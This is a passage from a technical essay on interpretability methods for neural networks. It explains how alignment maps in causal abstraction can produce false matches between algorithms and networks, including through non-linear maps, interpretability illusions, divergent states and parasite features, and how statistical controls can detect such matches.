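so the swap shifts the base's hidden state by an amount that depends only on the difference between source and base. Suppose the output is 1 when D2 exceeds 0.5. Going from a base with D1 = 0, D2 = 0 to a source with D1 = 1, D2 = 0 involves the same difference as going from D1 = 0, D2 = 1 to D1 = 1, D2 = 1. A rotated swap would therefore shift D2 by the same amount in both cases. But the algorithm requires the output to rise from 0 to 1 in one case and fall from 1 to 0 in the other. The same argument rules out every other linear map.

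### Five assumptions and a theorem

Someone chose this circuit to make a point, so it might be a rare exception. Sutter, Minder and colleagues prove in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that it isn't. If the alignment map can be any invertible function of each layer's hidden state, every algorithm for a task matches every network that meets five assumptions:

1. **We can list the inputs.** The list may be infinite, so texts and digital images qualify. Inputs made of arbitrary real numbers do not.
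2. **Different inputs produce different hidden states in every layer.** A layer that held only x + y and z would fail, because (1, 2, 3) and (2, 1, 3) would look the same. Sutter and colleagues prove that transformers with random starting weights meet this assumption with probability 1, if we ignore rounding.
3. **In every layer, some hidden state leads to each possible output, without a tie.** This can fail in a language model whose last layer is too narrow to make every word in its vocabulary the top choice, though such failures seem to be rare.
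4. **The network has enough room.** Each variable needs its own neuron, in an order that follows the steps of the algorithm, and every layer needs at least one neuron left over.
5. **The network solves the task.** If the source and the base are the same input, a swap changes nothing under any invertible map, so the network's own answer has to be right already.

Sutter and colleagues call these assumptions reasonable, and most of them are for large networks. None concerns the algorithm's intermediate steps, except the requirement that the network has room for them.

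The two-neuron AND network meets all five conditions, so we can test the theorem on an algorithm that the network plainly doesn't run. The invented algorithm first computes U, which is true when the two inputs differ. It then returns true if the first input is true and U is false. This gives the correct answer for all four input combinations.

No rotation makes U fit. Going from the base (1, 0) to the source (0, 0) changes the hidden state in the same way as going from (1, 1) to (0, 1), but the answer has to rise in one case and fall in the other. An unrestricted map can do it as follows:

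1. Number the inputs (0, 0), (0, 1), (1, 0) and (1, 1) from 1 to 4. Re-express each input's hidden state as its number written twice, so that (1, 0) becomes the pair 3, 3.
2. Let the first coordinate stand for U, and leave the second one over.
3. Perform a swap. With (1, 0) as the base and (0, 0) as the source, the result is the pair 1, 3. No input produces that pair, so we are still free to decide which hidden state it stands for.
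4. Ask the algorithm for its prediction, which here is "true". Pick any unused hidden state that makes the network output true, such as H1 = 2 and H2 = 1, and let the pair 1, 3 stand for it.
5. Do the same for the other eleven mixed pairs. Two of them need a hidden state that gives "true", and nine need one that gives "false".

All 16 swaps now agree with the algorithm. The map is a lookup table with one entry for each combination of source and base, and we used the algorithm to fill in every entry.

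The full proof uses the same idea with infinitely many inputs. Small changes in a hidden state cause only small changes in the network's output probabilities, so if one hidden state leads to a given output without a tie, all states close enough to it do too. Such a region contains more points than any list of inputs and swaps could use. For an algorithm with several steps, the proof works through the network layer by layer, keeping a record of the earlier variables in the leftover neurons.

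The construction relies very little on the fifth assumption. In step 4 we chose the network's answer for every swap between two different inputs, so the network's own answer matters only when an input is swapped with itself. With 1,000 inputs, that is 1,000 of the million ordered pairs. A network that got every answer wrong could therefore still match the algorithm on 99.9 per cent of swaps.

### Matching algorithms to untrained networks

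A map may exist that no search can find, so in practice it matters what a search finds in a network that cannot do the task. Geiger and colleagues tested this in the paper that introduced DAS. They froze equality networks with random weights, which gave the right answer half the time, and searched for the best rotation. The search could not raise IIA at all when the hidden layer was small, but IIA rose when the layer was orders of magnitude wider than the 16 numbers in the input.

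They took the result as a check that DAS cannot build entirely new behaviour out of random structure. That is a fair reading of the results for small networks, but the wide networks give it weaker support, because with enough random neurons to search through, even a rotation found directions with some of the right effects.

Sutter and colleagues went further and used non-linear maps, built as reversible networks. Each layer splits the hidden state into two halves and adds to the first an amount it computes from the second. The second half stays unchanged, so we can always undo the layer by recomputing the amount and subtracting it. The recoded circuit similarly keeps D1 and changes D2 by a rule that depends on D1. More layers make the map more flexible.

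On trained equality networks, non-linear maps scored close to 100 per cent in all three layers. Rotations had scored low in the third layer, which suggested that the two verdicts were no longer present there, but those low scores depended on the kind of map used.

In the best of five runs, the most flexible map scored over 80 per cent on the first layer of untrained equality networks. The test used new swaps with newly drawn random objects, so the map had not simply memorised its training examples. The map itself had probably learned to compare the objects, which the hidden state still contained.

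Sutter and colleagues got a more extreme result with four Pythia language models, which had between 31 million and 410 million parameters. The task was indirect object identification, which Chen and colleagues also gave GPT-2. The model must complete a sentence with the name of the person who receives an object. The hypothesised algorithm has one variable, which records whether the giver is named first or second, and the algorithm then picks the other name. Sutter and colleagues swapped half of the coordinates in the middle layer.

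Only the two larger models learned the task, but with a non-linear map, the algorithm matched untrained models of all four sizes perfectly. The two smallest models were harder to match after training than before, perhaps because training had confined their hidden states to fewer directions and made the sentence harder to recover.

The largest model began to be able to do the task at around step 3,000 of training. An eight-layer map scored near 100 per cent from the start. Maps with one or two layers reached a perfect score only later, and the rotation came close to a perfect score only in the fully trained model. The eight-layer map, which was the most flexible, was therefore the least informative about when the model had learned anything.

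### When the right algorithm is known

We can be sure that an untrained network contains no useful algorithm. An appendix to the same paper describes an experiment that may be more relevant to ordinary research, because the networks could do the task and the researchers knew how they did it. The task takes three pairs of objects, and the answer is true if the first two pairs both match or the last two both match.

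One algorithm computes those two conditions and returns true if either holds. Another computes whether the second pair matches and whether at least one of the other pairs matches, and returns true if both conditions hold. The two algorithms always give the same answer, just as ab + bc always equals b(a + c).

Sutter and colleagues trained a network so that separate groups of neurons in its second layer followed the first of these algorithms under swaps. With rotations, that algorithm scored close to 100 per cent and its rival about 75 per cent. They then trained another network to follow the rival, which scored close to 100 per cent with rotations, while the first algorithm scored about 65 per cent. A researcher using rotations could therefore have identified the right algorithm both times. With non-linear maps, the two algorithms scored almost the same, and a researcher could not have told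 which one either network was trained to run.

### The algorithm that would not fit

The "first object" algorithm for the equality task had already failed with rotations. In trained networks, it stayed near 50 per cent even with the non-linear map, although the theorem suggests that some map should work.

To find the reason, Sutter and colleagues first checked whether the hidden states had lost the object's identity, which would break the second assumption. They found no two inputs among 1.28 million with the same hidden state, and nine further runs with different random seeds found none either. They then scored the map on the swaps used to train it. It got no more than 55 per cent when trained on all 1.28 million swaps, but over 99 per cent when trained on only 1,000.

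So the map could memorise a small table but not a large one. Measurements of the hidden states suggest that this was because the network had pushed together objects it did not need to tell apart, and recovering them would have taken a map with very fine detail. In the third layer, the closest inputs with the same two verdicts were about 45 times closer together than the closest inputs with different verdicts. For the inputs themselves, the ratio was only about two.

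In their reply to the theorem, Geiger and colleagues say that multi-layered reversible networks could not learn the required maps. That is true of the first-object algorithm but not of the two-verdict algorithm or the one for indirect object identification, which are the worrying cases.

A search can also fail because the map was not trained well enough or long enough. The non-linear search found no match in one of five trained copies of the largest Pythia model, even though that copy had learned the task. Sutter and colleagues suspect that they had not trained the map well enough. They also saw scores stay low for a long time and then jump. In an untrained Pythia model, for example, the search made no progress between steps 4,000 and 6,000 and then suddenly improved. A researcher who stopped at step 5,000 would have reported that the algorithm did not fit.

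### Should the map be linear?

An obvious response is to allow only rotations. That would rule out the recoded circuit and the table for U, and it would have picked out the right algorithm in the experiment with three pairs. Another argument is that if a variable lies along a direction, a later neuron can read it with a single weighted sum, so the network can easily use it. For a similar reason, neuroscientists often use linear maps to compare brains with computational models.

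However, some networks store variables in other ways. Geiger and colleagues cite work by Csordás and colleagues, who trained small recurrent networks, which process a sequence one item at a time, to repeat lists of symbols. The trained networks store each symbol as a vector whose direction identifies the symbol and whose size gives its position in the list. If a symbol occurs twice, both occurrences lie along the same line, so we can't give each position its own direction. If we search only rotations, we could wrongly conclude that the network doesn't store positions.

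It is less clear how often this happens in large language models. In 2025, Geiger and colleagues knew of no pretrained model in which a causal variable had a non-linear representation. *Parasite Features* (2026) cites growing evidence that models use more complex representations than the linear hypothesis allows and recommends trying more flexible maps when simple ones fail.

The same paper found that even a linear map can be flexible enough to produce an untrustworthy match. Rotations failed to recover meaningful variables in tasks that needed a more flexible map, but a linear map less restricted than a rotation could match a variable through features that had no causal connection with it.

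Sutter and colleagues call this choice the non-linear representation dilemma. Researchers had faced the same problem with probes, because a sufficiently powerful probe can learn the task by itself. They never agreed on how powerful a probe should be. Moreover, a search that allows only rotations assumes that networks store variables linearly, so it cannot test whether they do.

Comparing maps may help. In the largest Pythia model, the rotation's score followed the model's accuracy during training much more closely than the non-linear map's did. Sutter and colleagues say this inclines them towards the linear hypothesis, though they cannot formally justify it. The rotation also sometimes scored higher than the model's accuracy, so it too may have learned part of the task. They advise deciding case by case. Someone with independent reasons to think a variable is linear can use rotations, and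 anyone else has to balance the map's accuracy against its complexity.

The rotation's success in earlier tests is stronger evidence than they acknowledge, at least for choosing a default. It distinguished two algorithms in networks where the researchers knew which was correct, and the non-linear map did not. That supports starting with rotations and testing further when a match appears only under a more flexible map.

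### Running an algorithm and explaining behaviour

Sutter and colleagues conclude that causal abstraction is uninformative about a network unless we also assume something about how networks store information. Geiger and colleagues draw a different conclusion from the same theorem. They are willing to say that a network implements an algorithm, in a minimal sense, if the two match under an invertible map of any kind.

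They say this because they think a causal explanation should identify what makes a difference to an outcome and how we could change it. A perfect match does both, since it specifies an intervention for every change to the algorithm's variables and lets us change one variable while leaving the others alone. They consider allowing only "natural" maps, or requiring a separate theory of what the hidden states represent, but point out that neither requirement follows from an interest in manipulation and control. They accept that, without such a requirement, every network meeting the five assumptions implements every algorithm for its task.

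With the table for U, we can make the AND network answer as that algorithm predicts, but only because we worked out each answer in advance and picked a hidden state that produces it. We can't use the table to predict what the network would do after a swap that isn't already in it.

Geiger and colleagues would probably agree, because they don't think that every true claim of implementation explains much. They argue that if we cared about only one fixed list of inputs and outputs, we could hardly ask for more than a perfect match. But we usually see a small sample of what a system does and want to know what it will do in other cases, including after further training. The task is often open-ended too. A good explanation should therefore predict behaviour we have not yet observed.

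Their example is a child who solves the sameness task with one pair of shapes and one pair of faces. We might explain this by saying that the child judges whether each pair is the same and then compares the two verdicts. If so, and if the child can tell an upward arrow from a downward one, the child should also succeed when arrows replace the faces. If the child fails, we were wrong to credit them with a general judgement of sameness.

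An algorithm can support predictions like this only if the network represents new inputs with the same variables. The arrows must produce the state that stands for "same" or "different" without anyone adding new entries to a table. Geiger and colleagues think this is unlikely if the map doesn't reflect how the network works. They cite experiments by Huang and colleagues in which variables found with linear maps helped predict a language model's behaviour on variants of a task. In one task, the model judged whether a price lay between two numbers, and a variant might give the price in Turkish lira instead of dollars.

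Sutter and colleagues, on the other side of the dispute, make a similar concession. They describe the map in their proof as an extreme form of overfitting, and say the theorem doesn't guarantee that anyone could learn such a map from limited data or that it would work on new inputs. Geiger and colleagues concede that matching causal structure is not enough for a good explanation, and that the right limits on the map may differ between brains and artificial networks, and from task to task. The two groups still disagree mostly about whether to call an unhelpful match an implementation.

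Sutter and colleagues also ran the kind of test needed in the child example. In their main language-model experiment, the test sentences were new but could contain names used to train the map. They repeated the experiment on the largest Pythia model with entirely different names in the test sentences. The untrained model had matched the algorithm perfectly before but no longer did, even with a non-linear map. In the trained model, the non-linear map still scored 100 per cent, and the rotation scored reasonably well.

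The algorithm does not depend on particular names, so a match that holds only for familiar names is not a match with that algorithm. But the choice of new inputs matters. The map for the untrained equality network was also tested on objects it had never seen, and it still scored over 80 per cent. Those objects came from the same random distribution as the map's training objects, and a map that had itself learned to compare such objects would handle new ones just as well.

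## Can a swap succeed by joining two unrelated parts of the network?

A flexible alignment map can pass the test by doing part of the computation itself. A rotation is too simple to do that, but it can still mislead by combining two parts of a network that never affect each other into one coordinate. A swap along that coordinate then turns a difference in one part into a change in the other.

### A false connection between two neurons

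Suppose a language model continues sentences such as "The woman next to the counter" with "is" or "are". Every subject is singular, so the answer is always "is". Only two of the model's hidden neurons, G and V, matter here. G is +1 for a feminine subject and −1 for a masculine one, but it has no outgoing weight, so it affects nothing else in the network. V is −0.5 on all of these sentences, and the model answers "are" only if V is above 0.

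Suppose we test an absurd algorithm in which feminine subjects take plural verbs and masculine subjects take singular ones. Swapping G never changes the answer. But we can also swap along the direction at 45 degrees between the two neurons, using the coordinate

$$Y = \frac{G + V}{\sqrt{2}}$$

With a masculine base at (−1, −0.5) and a feminine source at (1, −0.5), Y is √2 higher in the source. Moving the base by √2 along the 45-degree line adds 1 to each neuron. The new state is (0, 0.5), so V is above 0 and the model outputs "are", as the algorithm predicts.

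V was the same in the source and the base, so the swap changed V only because G differed. The only link between the two neurons was the coordinate we chose.

| Source | Base | State after the swap | Model | Algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| feminine | masculine | (0, 0.5) | plural | plural |
| masculine | feminine | (0, −1.5) | singular | singular |
| masculine | masculine | (−1, −0.5) | singular | singular |
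| feminine | feminine | (1, −0.5) | singular | plural |

Swaps between subjects of the same gender change nothing, so the algorithm fails when both are feminine. The rotated swap matches the algorithm in three of the four cases, while swapping G alone matches it in two. The example therefore shows a false causal effect, though the score is not perfect.

### An illusion in GPT-2

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, described this problem and looked for it in language models. They call a direction "disconnected" if changing it cannot affect the output, and "dormant" if it could affect the output but hardly varies between ordinary inputs. G is disconnected and V is dormant. Swapping along a mixture of the two can look like swapping a real variable.

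A swap can succeed by joining two unrelated parts, as in a network that copies a number x. Its three hidden neurons hold x, 0 and x, and the output is twice the second neuron plus the third. Swapping the third neuron from an input of 5 into an input of 1 changes the output from 1 to 5. A swap along the 45-degree direction between the first two neurons gives the state (3, 2, 1), which also makes the output 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. This swap works even though the first neuron is disconnected from the output and the second is always 0 in ordinary use.

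For a realistic case, they used GPT-2 small on indirect object identification, a task in which the model has to complete a sentence with the right name. The variable was again which of the two names comes first. They used DAS to find two directions for it. One was in the residual stream, the running list of numbers that every layer of a transformer reads and adds to. The other was in the MLP of layer 8, a small feed-forward network inside that layer. This MLP has 3,072 hidden neurons but adds only 768 numbers to the residual stream, so at least 2,304 dimensions of its hidden state have no effect on anything later. Wang and colleagues had already found that it contributes little to this task.

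The table gives the average reduction in the model's preference for the right name. A reduction above 100 per cent means the model prefers the wrong name on average.

| Part replaced | Preference removed | Answers flipped |
|---|---|---|
| MLP direction | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| MLP direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole MLP hidden state | −8% | 0.0% |
| Residual-stream direction | 140.7% | 74.8% |
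| Residual-stream direction without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |

The MLP direction loses most of its effect without the part that cannot influence the output, and replacing the whole MLP state has no useful effect at all. The residual-stream direction passes both checks. (No direction in the residual stream is cut off from everything later, so there Makelov and colleagues removed the part that three components known to copy the name do not read.)

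Overfitting does not explain the MLP result, because the test sentences used new names, objects, places and templates. Makelov and colleagues even found a direction with a stronger effect after replacing the MLP's weights with random numbers.

### Is "illusion" the right word?

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object that the same test would also rule out directions that everyone accepts. In the copying network, the third neuron is the obvious place to look for x, but its direction overlaps with directions that don't affect the output. If we remove that overlap and swap the value for x = 5 into a run where x = 1, the output is 1.8 instead of 5, so only 20 per cent of the effect remains.

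This figure depends on leaving the rest of the direction at its shortened length. By the same calculation, the supposedly illusory direction keeps 40 per cent. Makelov and colleagues instead describe the test as a swap along the whole line that the remaining part spans. A network with one output has only one such line, so both directions then give an output of 5. Neither version of the test can distinguish the good direction from the bad one in this network.

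Makelov and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that their labels for the copying network are artificial, since rotating the hidden layer can exchange the roles of the faithful and illusory directions. They reply that in a real transformer, such a rotation would have to mix MLP neurons with the residual stream.

Wu and colleagues conclude that inputs change hidden states in many directions, including some that later layers ignore, and that a faithful representation can overlap with those ignored directions. They would regard a confirmed case of the effect as an interesting fact about the network's causal structure rather than an illusion.

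They also find the GPT-2 evidence weak. They consider a swap that flips 4 per cent of answers a failure to find anything, and they point out that a measure based on the model's preference can exaggerate the effect. If a swap lowers the probability of the right name from 50.5 to 50.25 per cent, half the preference has gone but the answer is the same. That is true, but GPT-2 starts with odds of about 33 to 1 for the right name, and removing 46.7 per cent of an average preference lowers them to roughly 6.5 to 1. Several components can share one signal, so a change of this size in a single MLP would matter if the model used it.

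Wu and colleagues make a stronger criticism of a second experiment, in which Makelov and colleagues made GPT-2 XL complete "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Rome", using a direction trained on a single pair of facts. Wu and colleagues reply that this tests only an algorithm that returns the source's answer, and that a direction fitted to one pair is unlikely to work for others.

Overlap with ignored directions is therefore not enough to show that a direction is spurious. Better evidence is that swapping along the MLP direction has an effect, while replacing the whole MLP state does not. Makelov and colleagues consider another explanation, that the MLP holds two copies of the variable that normally cancel out and the swap changes only one, but they think it implausible that so many MLPs would contain such pairs. The result with random weights supports their judgement, because training could not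 have put two cancelling copies there.

The two sides agree on more than the titles suggest. Wu and colleagues repeated the search and also found the variable in the residual stream after layer 8, where swaps succeeded about 70 per cent of the time. Swaps in the MLP hardly ever succeeded. Geiger co-wrote both the reply and the conference version of the paper it criticises.

### States that no input produces

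In the two-neuron example, the swap created the state (0, 0.5), which no sentence produces. Grant and colleagues call such states divergent in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*. They prove that swapping separate coordinates will eventually create divergent states unless the natural states fill a box whose sides line up with the coordinates. For example, if the natural states fill a circle of radius 1, combining the first coordinate of (1, 0) with the second coordinate of (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which lies outside the circle. They also found that several common methods, including a version of DAS, produce divergent states in language models.

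A divergent state can be harmless, for instance if it differs from natural states only in ways that later layers ignore. They call it "pernicious" if it activates a hidden pathway, a part of the network that is inactive on ordinary inputs. Their example has three ReLU units whose total decides between classes A and B, and the third unit is inactive on every natural state. Adding the average difference between the classes to each of the two B states changes both answers to A. In one case, the answer changes only because the third unit becomes active, so the right answer comes from a mechanism the network doesn't normally use.

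The route the signal takes matters if we claim that the network uses this variable, but it may not matter if we only want to control the output. Grant and colleagues reduced divergence by training DAS to keep swapped states close to natural states with the same variable values. They warn that this lowers the risk without removing it, and they offer no general way to tell harmful cases from harmless ones.

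Such cases are hard to study in an ordinary model because nobody knows which successes are genuine. Liu and Chen (2026) solved this in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* by planting hidden pathways in four language models. The pathways were inactive on every test prompt, so the models behaved as before. If a swap succeeded with the pathways available but failed once they were disabled, it had depended on them.

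When DAS was trained on models with planted pathways that were visible in the activity of single units, 81 to 100 per cent of its successes on a gender task came mainly through those pathways. For verb agreement, where GPT-2's own signal is strong, the share was at most 7 per cent in GPT-2 but reached 76 per cent in the larger Qwen2.5-7B. Gradient descent favours whatever changes the output most easily, and a planted shortcut can be easier to use than the model's own mechanism.

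Distance from natural states did little to identify the false successes. On the gender task, swaps that worked through a planted pathway tended to be closer to natural states than genuine swaps were. Liu and Chen had more success with a test on later layers. It forces each neuron back into the range it has in ordinary runs with the same answer, then measures how much of the model's preference disappears.

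In models without planted pathways, at most 0.8 per cent of successful standard swaps, including those found by DAS, depended on neurons outside their normal range. The share was higher only when Liu and Chen barred DAS from the directions most likely to hold the real signal. About 30 per cent of the remaining successes on verb agreement in Qwen2.5-7B then looked suspicious. Liu and Chen call these only candidates, because nobody had planted a pathway in that model.

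The low rate for standard swaps is evidence against only one kind of pathway, in which single neurons leave their range. The same test detected 80 to 94 per cent of planted cases of that kind, but at most 2.6 per cent of planted cases in which every neuron stayed within its range and only the combination was unusual.

### Parasite features

A false connection does not need a dormant direction at all. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao, Boguraev and colleagues define the two ingredients more broadly:

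- A **discriminative direction** separates inputs by some property. Hidden states for inputs with the property lie beyond a threshold on one side, and the others lie beyond a threshold on the opposite side.
- A **steering direction** controls some behaviour. Pushing the hidden state far enough one way produces one kind of output, and pushing it far enough the other way produces the alternative.

An alignment map finds a parasite feature when it uses the discriminative direction to move the state along the steering direction, even though the two directions work independently in the network. The network may use either direction for something else, so a swap can produce a state that also occurs naturally with other inputs. The illusions that Makelov and colleagues describe are a special case of parasite features.

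The paper's main theorem concerns invertible linear maps, which are more flexible than rotations but far more limited than the unrestricted maps that can fit any algorithm. With such a map, swapping one coordinate changes the base's hidden state to

$$h' = h_b + \big(r \cdot (h_s - h_b)\big)\,w$$

Here r is the direction along which the swap measures the difference between source and base, and w is the direction in which it moves the base. With a rotation, r and w must be the same, but an invertible linear map requires only that r · w = 1. The swap can then measure the difference along one direction and move the base in another, as far as we like.

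Suppose V is −1.5 instead of −0.5. The 45-degree swap raises V by 1, more than any other angle would, but this only brings V to −0.5, so the answer stays singular. A linear map can instead measure G alone, where the difference is 2, and add all of it to V, which brings V to 0.5 and makes the answer plural.

According to the theorem, such a map exists if there is a discriminative direction for one property and a steering direction for some behaviour, and two further conditions hold. The two classes must be far apart along the discriminative direction compared with the spread within each class, and the hidden states must keep some distance from the thresholds at which the behaviour changes. The same amplification can then be strong enough that every swap between classes changes the output, yet weak enough that no swap within a class does. A similar theorem holds for rotations, but they cannot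 amplify, so the gap between the classes must be large compared with the range of states along the steering direction.

The proof shows that swaps within a class leave the network's own answer unchanged. The match is therefore perfect only if that answer already agrees with the algorithm's, which it did not in the two-neuron example. So the theorem holds only if the network already solves the task.

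### Making gender control the verb

Sutter, Yao and colleagues tested the absurd gender algorithm in pythia-1b, a language model with one billion parameters. They rotated the whole hidden state, applied a linear map to just two coordinates, and swapped one of the two. After training on 400 sentence pairs, swapping in the hidden state of a feminine subject pushed the model towards a plural verb on new sentences. A rotation alone had a less consistent effect.

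In GPT-2 medium, the rotation did about as well as the more flexible map, though the paper does not settle why. At its best layer, the rotation shifted the odds more than twelvefold towards the predicted verb form. The effect is false whichever map produces it, because English verbs do not agree with their subject's gender.

To see what the map had done, they moved prompts to many points in the plane formed by the two coordinates and recorded how the output changed. Masculine and feminine prompts lay apart along one diagonal, while moving along the other diagonal changed the verb. Moving a masculine prompt to where the feminine prompts naturally lie had no effect. The two-neuron network behaves the same way, since replacing both G and V with a feminine source's values gives (1, −0.5) and a singular verb.

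For genuine number agreement, by contrast, singular and plural subjects each lay in the region that produces verbs of the same number. The direction that separated the two kinds of subject could also be the direction that changed the verb.

The paper treats a right angle between the two directions as a sign of a parasite, but stretching the plane can change that angle. The output region each prompt lies in is a more reliable sign because stretching doesn't change it.

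### The case of the carried one

The "carry the one" variable in addition is a more worrying example. Nobody would seriously propose that gender controls verb number, but *MIB* had proposed the carry as a plausible step in how language models add two-digit numbers. If the base is 27 + 64, which needs a carry, and the source is 18 + 11, which does not, swapping the carry should change the answer from 91 to 81.

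Llama 3.1 8B gets over 99 per cent of these sums right, but searches using rotations had not found the carry in it. With the slightly more flexible map, swaps in layer 20 gave the predicted answers with high accuracy on 1,000 new problems. A researcher could easily have reported finding the carry.

In the plane, however, problems with and without a carry were separated along one diagonal, while the answer rose or fell by 10 along the other. Sutter, Yao and colleagues then trained the same kind of map to make the carry change the answer by each number from 1 to 9. Every version worked at least 96.6 per cent of the time, although no sensible method of addition uses a carry to add 7. The match for 10 may still be real, but these results remove most of the reason to believe it, because the method would have appeared to succeed with any number they chose.

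They also removed the two-dimensional subspace that the map had found. Accuracy fell from 99.1 to 98.8 per cent, whereas it averaged 99.12 per cent after removing random subspaces of the same size. If all digits are equally likely, 45 per cent of sums need a carry, so a model that stopped carrying would get nearly half of them wrong. The drop is about two and a half times the variation between the random removals, so the subspace may contribute a little, but the model evidently does not depend on it to carry.

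But networks can compensate for removed parts. A later layer might recompute the carry, or another direction might hold a second copy. Accuracy would then stay high even if the model normally used this subspace. The paper acknowledges this and calls the result strong evidence, not proof. Removing a subspace known to be genuine, such as the one for number agreement, would have helped show how large a drop to expect.

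The definition of a parasite feature is also incomplete, because it relies on an informal idea of two directions operating independently. Sutter, Yao and colleagues suggest that two directions are independent if they concern unrelated properties of the data, such as gender and verb number, or if moving along one has no effect on the decision that the other controls. A carry and a tens digit are clearly related, so in that case the judgement depends on the geometry, the removal and the success with every other number. The model may still represent the carry in some non-linear form that this search could not find.

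## How can a real match be told from a lucky one?

A search tries many alignments and keeps the best, so a high score may only reflect how many it tried. The score of a single alignment chosen in advance can mostly be trusted. The carry in Llama 3.1 8B looked like a real match until the researchers ran the same search for other numbers.

### How many alignments and how many swaps?

Suppose that a wrong alignment agrees with the algorithm on any one swap with probability c. It passes n independent swaps with probability cⁿ, so it fails at least one with probability 1 − cⁿ. If we test M unrelated wrong alignments, the chance that every one of them fails somewhere is (1 − cⁿ) multiplied by itself M times. The chance that at least one passes everything is therefore

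$$1-(1-c^n)^M$$

In a task with two equally likely answers, a wrong alignment might predict the result of each swap correctly with probability c = 0.5. If a search tests 1,000 wrong alignments on ten swaps each, the probability that at least one gets a perfect score is 0.62. With 30 swaps each, the probability is about one in a million.

The table gives the number of swaps needed to bring this probability below 5 per cent. The last row uses H1's score in the AND network.

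| Chance of passing one swap | 1 alignment | 1,000 alignments | 1,000,000 alignments |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5 | 15 | 25 |
| 0.75 | 11 | 35 | 59 |
| 15/16 | 47 | 154 | 261 |

The number of swaps needed grows slowly with the size of the search. When c is 0.5, searching a thousand times as many alignments requires only ten more swaps. Alignments that are nearly right are much harder to rule out.

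Researchers rarely require a perfect score, and more wrong alignments will pass a lower threshold. If 1,000 alignments each have an even chance of succeeding on each of 100 swaps, the best will score 66 per cent or more in 59 per cent of searches. With 10,000 swaps, the best will usually score below 52 per cent.

The formula assumes independent swaps, but real swaps often share inputs. Suppose a researcher tests the neuron that acts as x + y except when the base's z is 7, using 20 random inputs and all 400 swaps among them. The neuron fails on about 9 per cent of all possible swaps, so 400 independent swaps would almost certainly include a failure. But these 400 swaps use only 20 bases, which gives the researcher only 20 chances to draw a z of 7. About 12 per cent of the time, none of the 20 inputs has one, and all 400 swaps pass.

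Alignments also resemble one another, so the formula overestimates the chance of a false perfect score. If the 1,000 alignments are really ten groups of 100 near-copies, the search has only about ten separate tries, and that chance on ten swaps drops from 0.62 to 0.01. No matter how the alignments are related, the chance can't exceed M × cⁿ if the swaps are independent.

With a learned rotation, there is no M to put into the formula, because the search moves through a continuum of alignments. Gradient descent also moves towards alignments that fit, so it can reach a false match that random tries would hardly ever hit. The simplest remedy is to test the search's single final alignment on swaps the search never used, so that M is 1 again for that test.

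### Keeping data out of the search

It is better to divide the inputs between the search and the test before pairing them. Three digits give 1,000 inputs and a million ordered pairs. If a researcher divides the pairs instead, with 800,000 for the search and 200,000 for the test, almost certainly every input in the test pairs also appeared in the search. A map that had memorised one entry for each input could then pass, though it would be useless on a new input. Dividing the inputs first, with 800 for the search and 200 for the test, gives 640,000 search pairs and 40,000 test pairs. The 320,000 mixed pairs stay out of both.

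A lucky match can still hold on new inputs if they are too similar to the training inputs. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, the match in an untrained language model held on new sentences but failed on new names. The test inputs should therefore differ from the training inputs in whatever the algorithm treats as irrelevant.

Test data also stop giving a fair test if they are used to choose the result. Suppose someone runs DAS in 12 layers, from five starting points in each, and reports the alignment that does best on the held-out swaps. They have searched over 60 candidates, so an unbiased final score needs a third set of swaps that was not used to train or choose the alignment.

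Testing a map on held-out data shows whether it has only memorised its training swaps, but it doesn't catch a false match that also holds on new data, such as the direction in GPT-2's MLP.

### The same search on an untrained network

We can also run a search where there is nothing to find, to measure what it turns up by chance. In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis of the time linked parts of its brain to the emotions in the pictures, because it tested many locations without correcting for how many it tested.

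*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* applies the same idea to neural networks. In one demonstration, a BERT with random weights processes 300 sentences from film reviews. Some directions in its hidden states correlate with whether a review is positive, at the usual 5 per cent significance threshold. Correcting for the number of directions tested would remove these findings. It is harder to rule out an effect that is large compared with guessing but no larger than the effect in a random network.

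For such cases, the paper proposes a significance test. The researcher runs the whole analysis on the trained network, repeats it on B randomised copies, and calculates

$$p = \frac{1 + \text{number of copies that score at least as high}}{B+1}$$

With 20 copies, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or 0.048. With 100, it is 0.0099.

Sentiment probes on every layer of the trained BERT beat guessing by a wide margin, but none did significantly better than probes on 100 random copies of the model. For parts of speech, only probes on the middle layers did significantly better than those on the random copies. The other layers may still contain the information, since much of it is already present in the word embeddings, the vectors that a model looks up for each word before any layer processes them, and it survives a pass through random layers.

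In a third experiment, probes predicted the latitude and longitude of places from Pythia-160m's hidden states for their names. This time the random copies kept the trained embeddings, which alone explained about 45 per cent of the variation in location. By the last random layer, this had fallen to about 38 per cent. The trained layers did better than the random ones, and the difference was clearly significant in the last few layers.

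These experiments used probes, but a researcher could also run the same DAS search on each random copy and compare the IIA scores. If all the weights are random, the comparison shows whether training mattered at all. If only the layers before the tested hidden state are random, it shows whether those layers learned something that helps the match.

With swaps, unlike probes, an untrained network can have a lower IIA simply because it can't do the task. In the logic task with optional negations, a trained network scores 75 per cent even at a location that has no effect, while an untrained network that guesses scores about 50. A separate score for the swaps that should change the answer under the hypothesised algorithm avoids this problem.

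Some false matches also depend on training. The absurd gender algorithm relied on directions that an untrained network may not have. In that case, the trained network could match the algorithm better than every random copy, even though gender doesn't control the verb.

### The same search for a wrong algorithm

A researcher can catch a match of that kind by keeping the trained network and searching it for something known to be false. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) introduced this method for probes. Its probes labelled each word in a sentence with one of 45 parts of speech, using hidden states from ELMo, an early language model. For the control task, Hewitt and Liang gave each word in the vocabulary a random label, which stayed the same wherever the word appeared. Grammar doesn't predict these labels, so the probe has to memorise them. Hewitt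 and Liang define a probe's selectivity as its score on the real task minus its score on the control task.

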